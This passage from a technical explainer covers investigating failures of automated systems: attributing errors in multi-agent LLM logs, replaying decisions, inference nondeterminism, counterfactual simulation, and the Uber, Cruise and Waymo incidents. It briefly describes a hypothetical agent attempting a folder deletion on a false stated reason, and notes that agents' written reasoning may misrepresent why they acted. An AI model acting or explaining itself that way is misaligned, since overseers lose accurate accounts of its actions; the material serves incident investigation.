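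Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures, mainly with the model GPT-4o. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly halved the log and kept the half it judged to contain the error. Reading everything at once was best for finding the agent at fault, and was correct in 53.5 per cent of cases. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was correct in only 14.2 per cent. Random guesses would have scored about 21 per cent for the agent and 12 per cent for the step on the same mix of logs. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures found almost none of the exact steps. They were more useful for narrowing the search. On logs from one hand-built system, reading everything at once found the exact step in about 4 per cent of cases but came within five steps of it in 43 per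 cent.

Results have improved a great deal since then, partly because newer methods organise the log before looking for the faulty step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model work out which steps used the results of earlier ones, then mark suspicious steps and trace how their effects spread. In one log, an agent retrieved a correct ranking of films at step 12, another agent left out a film when it compared two rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The trace leads to step 16 because the retrieved ranking was correct. The method found the right agent in 72.3 per cent of the Who&When logs and the exact step in 52.7 per cent. The same underlying model found only 17.9 per cent of the exact steps when it read each log in a single pass, so most of the improvement in this comparison came from the procedure.

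In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) start from the final result and select the steps connected to it by handoffs between agents or by repeated details, such as the same number. They found 46.7 per cent of the exact steps on Who&When, but they gave the model the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps, they found 23.6 per cent without supplying the answers.

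Newer commercial models also do better without special procedures. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models found the exact step in 43 to 52 per cent of the short Who&When logs and 25 to 39 per cent of the long ones. The percentages for the long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, where each log would account for 3.6 percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little.

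Other benchmarks use errors that researchers planted. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro's developers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. These labels are more reliable than an expert's opinion because the researchers know what they changed, but planting errors also makes the task easier. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a log, and it found 90.9 per cent of the planted errors in the text runs. The same method found 27.1 per cent of the errors in TraceElephant, a set of 218 failures that arose naturally.

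| Method | Logs | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, with task answers | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant | Not tested | 27.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

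Log length explains part of the accuracy gap between planted and natural errors, since the TraceElephant logs average 27 steps and those with planted errors about six. The planting may explain some of the rest. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words and removed the task descriptions, their program still found 86.8 per cent of the planted errors. It evidently did not need the meaning of the text to find most of them, perhaps because an inserted error differs in form from the steps around it. Accuracy on real incidents will probably be closer to the TraceElephant and LongRCA figures.

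A label that looks correct may name something that accompanied the failure without causing it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from an accompanying event by reading a finished log. They point out that one study of agent failures often found poor checking of results in successful runs too. They also examined a collection of attacks on agents in which 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6 per cent of the classified tasks had placed the attack there, so the first figure does not show that agents are especially weak at handling such responses. Logs of successful runs provide a comparison here, as baseline windows do for a robot.

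Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to return the agent to a saved state, change only the suspected cause, and let it continue. One of their examples is ChainSWE, a test in which a coding agent fixes a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when the researchers restored a correct copy of the program before each one, and 36.5 per cent when the agents had to build on their own earlier work. Many of the later failures therefore came from the state of the files, although a log would record them as mistakes in the later fixes.

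### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Unlike a robot's network, many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can keep that text. The reasoning is another output of the same model, so it may omit something that influenced the action or give a reason that had no influence. An investigator should test it against other evidence before accepting it as an explanation.

Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder because, according to its reasoning, the disk is full, and a permission check blocks the request. The investigator can first look up the disk reading in the log. If the disk was 40 per cent free, the stated reason was false, and the agent may have misread the tool's output or never checked it.

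If the disk was full, the investigator can change the reading to half empty and rerun the decision, perhaps 20 times because the model's choices vary. The investigator also has to remove the original reasoning from the agent's history, or the model may just follow it. If the agent requests the deletion in 19 of 20 runs with the original reading and 18 of 20 with the new one, the full disk made little difference. A fall to 2 of 20 would support the stated reason. An agent can also have two reasons that are each enough to prompt the deletion, so the investigator should change likely reasons together as well as separately.

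Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of change to an agent's history:

- repair an error in it;
- keep the words the same but attribute them to a different source, such as a user or a tool;
- replace a passage with neutral text of the same length;
- insert an error where there was none.

The neutral text is a control. If it changes the agent's action as much as the repair does, the content of the error was probably not what mattered.

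Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers showed models identical wrong claims, either as the model's own earlier thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models explicitly corrected the claim more often when it came from elsewhere, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. An agent that repeats its own mistake without comment may therefore be able to recognise the same mistake when it comes from another source. If the agent's reasoning shows no doubt, that is only weak evidence that nothing in its history could have warned it.

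A model's written answer can also omit information that its internal activity contains. Zheng and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to find the failed step from a model's internal activity as it read a Who&When log. In the short logs, a model with 7 billion parameters found 14.3 per cent of the failed steps with the best prompt, while the probe found 47.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that models often have the information but do not express it. Part of the gap may arise because the probe learned from labelled logs and the prompted model did not. In a further test, they strengthened the link between the parts of the network that attend to the failed step and the parts that write the answer. The model then answered correctly 30.2 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had not been using some of the information. But choosing those parts also required labelled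 examples, and the experiment covered only small models.

In these experiments, the models judged claims or read other agents' logs. The experiments did not measure how often agents misstate the reasons for their own actions, so an investigator cannot use the results to accept or dismiss an agent's reasoning in a particular incident.

The log should also distinguish reasoning the agent wrote before the action from an explanation requested afterwards. When an operator asks the agent why it tried to delete the folder, the model generates a new answer from the text in its context, which may now include the refusal and the operator's question. That answer could plausibly attribute the attempt to the full disk even if the earlier decision had depended on something else.

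## Replaying the incident and asking what would have happened

To find out why the delivery robot proposed a left turn, an investigator can use replay, which means feeding the logged observations into a saved copy of the robot's software. Replay can reproduce the decision because the logged observations stay the same whatever the software does now. To find out whether the robot would have hit a wall by turning, the investigator needs a simulation, which calculates new observations from a model of the robot and its surroundings.

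Replay stops working as soon as the investigator assumes a different action, because each observation depends on the actions before it. A second after the rejection at step 48,212, the robot had braked to a stop. If it had made the proposed turn with nothing in its way, it would by then have been about 0.8 metres from that spot and facing 35 degrees further left, and its camera would have recorded images that the log doesn't contain.

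### What an exact replay needs

An exact replay has to match the original run in seven respects.

| Requirement | How a mismatch can change the decision |
|---|---|
| Weights | A retrained network is a different policy, even if its file name is the same |
| Code | A newer library may calculate the same function in a different way |
| Preprocessing | A slightly different crop shifts every object in the image |
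| Memory state | The policy starts without the effect of earlier images |
| Random seeds | The seed alone is not enough if the replay starts partway through, because the original run had already used some of the random numbers |
| Message timing | The software may combine an image with the wrong laser scan |
| Hardware behaviour | Another processor may round results differently |

Differences in message timing are easy to overlook, but they can make the same inputs produce different behaviour. Many robots use ROS 2, a framework in which separate programs exchange messages. A program runs a function, called a callback, when a message arrives or a timer expires. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) explains that when several callbacks become ready at about the same time, ROS 2 starts with whichever arrives first. Computing times and network delays also affect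 the order.

A small change in timing during the replay could reverse the rejection at step 48,212. The stopping-distance monitor had calculated 0.18 metres, just below its limit of 0.20. If the latest scan arrived late, the monitor would use the previous step's scan, in which the obstacle was 7.5 centimetres further away, so it would calculate 0.255 metres and pass the action. To prevent this, the recorder can log which messages each program used at each step, and the replay can deliver them in the same order.

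Some researchers remove the variation. *RSLCPP* (2026) presents a software library that fixes the order and timing of callbacks, so that a simulation gives the same result on different computers. In *One Behavior, Out of Order*, Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026) have every component read its inputs and write its outputs at predefined moments, so that an application behaves in exactly one way for any given set of inputs. But if the real robot was running ordinary ROS 2, a rerun with these tools produces one order that could have occurred, and the investigator still needs the log to check whether it did.

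### Rounding and batches

Even with identical weights and inputs, a network's output can depend on the order in which the processor adds numbers, because processors round each result to a fixed number of digits. Suppose a processor keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But if the processor adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

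A neural network adds up thousands of products for each output, and a graphics processor splits these sums into pieces to calculate in parallel. *CoRun* (2026) describes how the size of the pieces and the order of addition can change with the size of the batch, the group of requests that the processor handles together. A company that runs a language model for many customers puts their requests into shared batches, so an agent's output can depend on how many other people are using the service.

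*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying results. The variation had commonly been attributed to the unpredictable order in which a processor's cores finish their work, but a language model typically uses no operations whose result depends on that order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor, for example, gives identical results every time.

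The lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, a setting that always selects the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word). The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The two options probably had almost equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference could reverse their order. Each later token depended on the text already written, so the answers could then diverge further. In an agent's output, the first difference could be in a file name or a command.

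The lab then switched to batch-invariant operations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds (62 per cent longer than normal) with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a 34 per cent slowdown for SGLang, a program for running language models.

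Other measurements show a larger slowdown. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52 per cent in tokens per second when Llama 3 models use SGLang's deterministic mode. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower operations and the rate fell to about 415. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic mode for debugging and verification.

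If an investigator switches on deterministic mode only after an incident, the replay will give the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer the agent gave originally. To reproduce the original answer, the operator needs to have used that mode during the incident or recorded enough about the batches to recreate them. Batch-invariant operations aren't enough on their own. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and cache determine what those operations receive, so the whole system has to be deterministic. Results can also vary with the type of graphics processor and how several processors share a model, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

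If an exact replay is impossible, the investigator can feed the agent's recorded text back into the model and look at the score of each token. If the agent ran at a temperature of zero, every recorded token should have the highest score or be within rounding error of it. A token with a much lower score suggests that the investigator has the wrong model or settings, or that someone has altered the text.

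The delivery robot's network processes one image at a time, which avoids the batch problem. An investigator should also replay the 180 glare images one at a time, because replaying them in one batch would be faster but could change the rounding. If the network outputs a turn of 35.001 degrees per second in the replay instead of 35, the match is close enough for most purposes. Replaying some normal driving first would show how large such differences usually are.

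### AeroCopilotBench

Replay is much easier when software defines the whole environment. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks, such as restarting an engine in flight, in a simulated cockpit. The models read instruments and set controls through tool calls. The simulator rejects invalid calls without changing the cockpit, but it carries out valid calls that are unsafe and logs the violation. A fixed set of variables describes the cockpit completely, and fixed rules determine how each call changes them. Replaying the same calls from the same starting state always produces the same final state and log.

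In such an environment, an investigator can also test a different action without estimating its effects. In one run, a model read an electrical-fire warning at turn 19 and ended the task at turn 20 anyway. An investigator could rerun the first 19 turns, change a control instead of ending the task, and see how the simulated cockpit would have responded.

However, only the environment is repeatable. Each model attempted each task three times, and 268 of the 876 combinations of model and task (30.6 per cent) had both successes and failures. An engineer can therefore easily mistake luck for a successful repair. If a model normally succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the next run after a change that has no effect still has a 60 per cent chance of success, but the chance of five successes in a row is only about 8 per cent.

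Nobody can restore a real pavement to its exact state at step 48,212. The log doesn't include the grip of each tyre, the wind or what a pedestrian was about to do, and no list of variables could cover everything that might matter. Even AeroCopilotBench leaves out continuous flying, which would be harder to reproduce. Its models handle only separate actions such as setting switches, and its tasks assume a human pilot controls the flight path.

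Software agents outside a test environment fall somewhere in between. An investigator may be able to restore an agent's files from a backup, but an online service may respond differently today than it did during the incident. The log also contains no responses to requests the agent never made.

### The outcome nobody observed

The question "What would have happened without the rejection?" can mean several things. If the monitor had allowed only the action at step 48,212, it would probably have rejected the next one. If someone had switched the monitor off, the policy could have steered into the wall or corrected itself. An investigator could also assume that the robot repeated the proposed action for three seconds, which is the easiest case to calculate but ignores any correction by the policy. Simulating the incident with the monitor off is the best test of whether the robot needed the monitor.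 The investigator should report which version the simulation used.

The simulation should also use the data logged after the rejection. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a red car that comes out of a side street while the recording vehicle drives towards an intersection. Suppose an investigator asks what the camera would have recorded if the vehicle had accelerated. The red car would still have come out, so a correct answer has to include it. A simulation that uses only data from before the decision could easily leave it out.

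Zhang and colleagues follow a method from causal theory that has three steps:

1. Abduction: use the whole log, including what happened after the decision, to infer the state of the world at the time.
2. Action: replace the recorded action with the alternative.
3. Prediction: calculate what follows from that state and the new action.

In their notation, the answer is p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺), where Y_a′ is the video under the alternative action a′, H is the history before the decision and F⁺ is the recording after it. An ordinary prediction, p(Y | H, a′), leaves out F⁺.

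Zhang and colleagues tested the difference on two world models, neural networks that generate video of a possible future from earlier images and a chosen action. In real driving, no one can observe what a different action would have led to, so they used a simulator that could rerun the same scene with a different action. Ordinary predictions from both models didn't match the true result. When the researchers transferred evidence from the later images into the new camera view, the models recovered much of what had been missing. This is another reason to keep several seconds of data after a rejected action. If a cyclist appears two seconds after the delivery robot brakes, a simulation of the left turn should probably include the same cyclist.

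The method assumes that other road users would have moved as they did in the recording. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption only for the first second or so, because drivers take about that long to notice and react to a change. After that, a cyclist might have braked or swerved to avoid the turning robot, so the recording is a less reliable guide to what would have happened.

### When half a metre is not enough

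Suppose the delivery robot is following a pedestrian who is 0.92 metres ahead and walking away at 1.36 metres per second. The policy proposes to continue straight at 1.5 metres per second. The stopping-distance monitor treats every obstacle as stationary, calculates that the robot would have 0.17 metres left after stopping, and rejects the action. An investigator simulates the next three seconds with the monitor switched off and both speeds constant. The robot gains 0.42 metres on the pedestrian, leaving a clearance of 0.5 metres, so the rejection appears to have been unnecessary.

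However, the pedestrian might have slowed down. If a simulation leaves out a constant acceleration *a*, its position error after *t* seconds is ½*at*². An acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared therefore gives an error of

½ × 0.2 × 3² = 0.9 metres.

If the pedestrian had slowed at that rate, the robot would have hit them after about 2.4 seconds. The change from a normal walk to a slow stroll would have been easy to miss. The investigator therefore can't tell from the simulated clearance of 0.5 metres whether the rejected action would have caused a collision. After one second, the error would be only 0.1 metres and the simulated clearance 0.78 metres, so the investigator could be much more confident that the robot would not have hit the pedestrian by then.

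A single result hides this uncertainty, so the investigator should report a range. To do this, the investigator lists the uncertain inputs, uses evidence to set limits for each, and runs the simulation many times with different values within those limits. Baseline windows, for example, may show how much pedestrians usually change speed. The table shows the results when only the pedestrian's acceleration varies and every value within the limits is equally likely. A negative clearance means a collision.

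| Limits on acceleration | Clearance after 3 seconds | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 m/s² | 0.05 to 0.95 m | None |
| ±0.2 m/s² | −0.4 to 1.4 m | 22% |
| ±0.4 m/s² | −1.3 to 2.3 m | 36% |

With the narrowest limits, the investigator can conclude that there would have been no collision, because even the worst case leaves a gap. With the other two, the outcome is uncertain. The percentages also depend on the probability assigned to each acceleration, which may be little more than a guess, so it is useful to report the deceleration at which the outcome changes. Here, the robot would have hit the pedestrian within three seconds if the pedestrian had slowed at more than about 0.11 metres per second squared, and readers can judge how likely that was.

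Errors in other inputs can matter just as much. If the speed sensor read 0.1 metres per second too low, the clearance after three seconds would be 0.3 metres smaller. The investigator should vary these inputs together, because two errors that are harmless separately may add up to a collision. The policy might also have slowed down as the gap closed. Including that response requires simulated camera images realistic enough for the policy to react as it would on the street.

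### Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues looked for every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They found 107, of which 72 had sufficient records and met their other conditions. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without being told the purpose of the reconstructions or that Waymo would use them.

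The researchers then replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software, one at a time. In 52 simulations the software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action led to the crash, and in 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react. Because the software might have avoided some crashes simply by driving more slowly and arriving later, the researchers usually adjusted its starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They also simulated the range, field of view and delay of the sensors.

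The researchers ran each case five times and reported the worst result, because both the software and the simulator can behave differently from run to run. When they did not know exactly when a traffic light had changed from green to amber, they tried the possible times in half-second steps and again reported the worst result.

| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Collision unchanged |
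|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The perfect result for initiators is limited evidence of the software's ability, because many of the human drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned across traffic, which software following its normal rules would not do. The study also did not test whether the software might cause other crashes that a human would avoid. The responder simulations are a better test, because someone else created the danger. In all three unchanged collisions, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four collisions that became less severe, another vehicle turned left across the software's path, and the software reduced its impact speed by 19 to 66 per cent.

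In every case, all five runs gave the same result, either a collision or no collision. This shows that random variation in the software had little effect, but it doesn't test the accuracy of the reconstructions. Each crash had only one reconstruction, apart from changes to the timing of traffic lights, and most reconstructions left out other traffic. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the software only narrowly avoided some intersection crashes, and propose varying the uncertain details in future work. If slightly different speeds turned three of the avoided crashes into collisions, the success rate for responders would fall from 82 to 74 per cent.

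Another objection is that the study assumes how other road users would have reacted. In its simulations, they take no action to avoid the crash, even if the real person did. The researchers call this conservative because people often brake before an imminent collision, which would give Waymo's software more time. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) partly supports this, finding that road users in real crashes mostly slowed down.

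But braking doesn't always help. A driver turning left might see the software's car approaching and stop in its path, when continuing would have cleared the intersection just in time. Assuming that the other driver doesn't react is therefore probably conservative on average, but not in every crash. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) still has the other vehicle follow a predetermined path.

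The study also compares the software with the drivers who crashed, some of whom were drunk or distracted. A follow-up a year later by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues set a harder standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* compared the software with a model of a sober human who is always watching the danger, using the 16 responder cases in which avoiding a collision required sudden braking or steering. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and the model of the human prevented 10. Both were tested on the same reconstructions, so some of the errors should cancel out, but a difference of two crashes is too small to establish much.

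The follow-up also cites Waymo's record for 2019, which lists 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects in 6.1 million miles of automated driving. Of these, 18 were real and 29 were simulated. An operator that counts simulated contacts should report them separately from real ones and state the assumptions behind the simulations.

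## What logs showed in four investigations

The delivery robot is an invented example whose log holds whatever the investigator needs. In real investigations, the company that built the controller has usually chosen what to record for its own engineers, and it may also decide what outsiders can see. Those choices limited what investigators could learn about three incidents with automated cars and one with software agents.

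### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

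The investigators had an unusually complete record. Uber gave them sensor, classification and planning data for the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads. The car had eleven cameras for driving and three more for monitoring the fleet, one of which faced the operator. Uber also supplied a video of everything shown on the dashboard tablet. Volvo's control modules stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. Their data on the car's motion matched Uber's, so that part of the timeline did not depend on Uber's recorder alone.

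| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
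| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

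The radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The car could have stopped in that distance by braking at less than 2 metres per second squared, only slightly harder than the delivery robot does. The system reported no sensor faults, and the failure was in how the software handled the detections.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, including the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It treated an "other" object as stationary and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

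An investigator could easily miss this fault in a single record. The entry at 3.9 seconds, for example, describes a vehicle that will continue along the next lane, as most vehicles do. The repeated changes show up only in the sequence, and a recorder that kept only 5 seconds of history would have missed the first two entries.

### One second without braking

Uber had defined an emergency as a hazard that the car could avoid only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or by changing its deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave no warning of the delay. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

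After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision within its limits. Because it could not, the software sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. An investigator would classify the response as late, although the software had followed its specification throughout. Rerun on the logged inputs, it would have suppressed braking again, so the fault was in the design.

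Removing only the delay, the most striking entry in the log, would have changed little. Based on the speeds in the table, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Without the delay, the software would still have calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits. It would have given the same warning and begun the same gradual slowdown a second earlier.

If Uber had also allowed the software to brake just to reduce the force of the impact, the deceleration would have taken more than a second to reach the permitted maximum, and the car would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres, but the brakes would have had to act almost instantly for the car to stop in time. Uber later removed the delay,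 allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could change from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.

The car slowed by nearly 6 miles per hour before the impact. The software had planned this deceleration 3.6 seconds before impact because the route included a right turn at the next junction. An investigator who had the speed column but no record of the car's plans could mistake the slowing for a weak attempt to brake for the woman.

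### The disabled factory brakes

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was in control. Uber and Volvo considered the two companies' systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo's warning and braking system was disabled, so it left no record of decisions to examine, and Volvo used a simulation to estimate what it would have done. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying the woman's walking speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds, slightly before Uber's software detected an emergency. In 17 versions the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to leave its path. In the other three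 it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so the real system might have done worse.

Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weaker evidence of general improvement, because Uber had changed the software after the crash and then tested it on the same crash.

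### Checking the operator's account

The operator told investigators that she had been using the dashboard tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log shows no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Video from the camera facing her shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in about the last three minutes. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors.

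The forward video does not reliably show what the driver could have seen. The woman appears in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the recording. In a police test, an officer could see a person in similar clothing from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew where to look, so the test shows that the woman would have been visible, but not how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

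Because of a slight communication delay, the investigators could not tell whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel. The order made no practical difference because only 0.02 seconds were left.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet, according to Luu's notes on one of the investigations. She survived.

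Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine the events and the company's dealings with regulators and the media. Both reports came out in January 2024.

In Exponent's second-by-second account, the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision (IoT M2M Council, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). After the taxi itself hit her, it failed to detect where she was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and misjudged its own position (Carrier Management, 2024). As a result, it drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

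The taxi was trying to pull over, which is a reasonable fallback after a minor scrape but dangerous when someone may be under the car. The software therefore had to work out what kind of collision had just happened. Ordinary driving almost never tests this ability, so a record of thousands of uneventful miles would have been little evidence of whether the software had it.

Data that ended at the first stop would have given an investigator a misleadingly favourable account, in which another driver caused the danger and the taxi hit the woman and stopped. An ordinary crash recorder could easily have produced that account. Under the UN limit of 250 milliseconds after time zero, its speed-change record would have covered only about 2 metres of travel at 18.6 miles per hour, and a slow restart might not have triggered a second recording. The start of the pull-over should itself have triggered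 a recording that continued until the manoeuvre ended.

Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Electrek (2024) reports that the company said it had tried to send regulators the full video, but that they received only part of it. Quinn Emanuel's report attributed this to internet connection problems. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said, among other things, that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement at a meeting the morning after the crash.

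A receipt with the video's length and hash would have shown at once that some of the footage was missing. It would not have resolved the separate complaint about what Cruise's staff told the regulator. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports the consequences for the company: its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff.

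A commentary from Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot fully check the technical findings. It also notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants, which doesn't make its findings wrong but does make the redactions harder to accept. With the full data, another engineer could correct the three errors one at a time and in combination to find which of them caused the taxi to move instead of staying in place.

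### Waymo in Austin, 2026

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove past a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. A preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened:

1. The bus stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The taxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it.
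2. While the taxi waited, three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi's software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus, and the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The taxi drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it did the same.

There was no crash. The bus had several outside cameras, including some that film vehicles passing the stop arms, so the investigators had video that did not come from Waymo. The written exchange records only a question, an answer and a departure consistent with the answer, so investigators need images to establish that the answer was wrong.

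The exchange also helps distinguish this incident from an earlier software fault. In *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Axios (2025) reported that Waymo had found a problem that contributed to taxis slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and in December notified regulators of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The January incident would have looked the same to a witness, but the taxi stopped, its software requested help, and it set off only after a person gave the wrong answer. An engineer who treated the two as one fault might keep changing the bus detector when the remote-assistance process also needed attention.

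The assistant's mistake only partly explains the incident, because Waymo's system allowed the taxi to leave after a single "No". The question also combined two matters, so the assistant may have thought that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. Two separate questions would have produced a more useful log and perhaps a better answer.

The preliminary report does not explain why the assistant answered "No". To find out, investigators would need the images the assistant received, their quality and delay, and the time the assistant took to reply. They would also need the software's estimated probability that the signals were active. If that estimate was 95 per cent, the system should have treated the "No" as a conflict to resolve before moving. If it was only 50 per cent, the reason for asking is clearer, and the investigation should look more closely at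 the assistant's view of the scene.

The Board's account was still preliminary in September 2026. The Board has also been examining a similar event in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy.

### The incidents after Waymo's update

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US regulator NHTSA opened a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The query will assess whether the software update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier evaluation happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the regulator's filing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

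Most of the incidents happened after the update, so the problem continued, but the update may still have reduced the rate of incidents. If the evaluation covered, for example, three months of school before the update and six months after it, two-thirds of the incidents would have happened after the update at an unchanged rate. Even if the update had cut the rate by 40 per cent, about 55 per cent of the incidents would have happened after it. A fair comparison requires the number of times that taxis met stopped school buses in each period.

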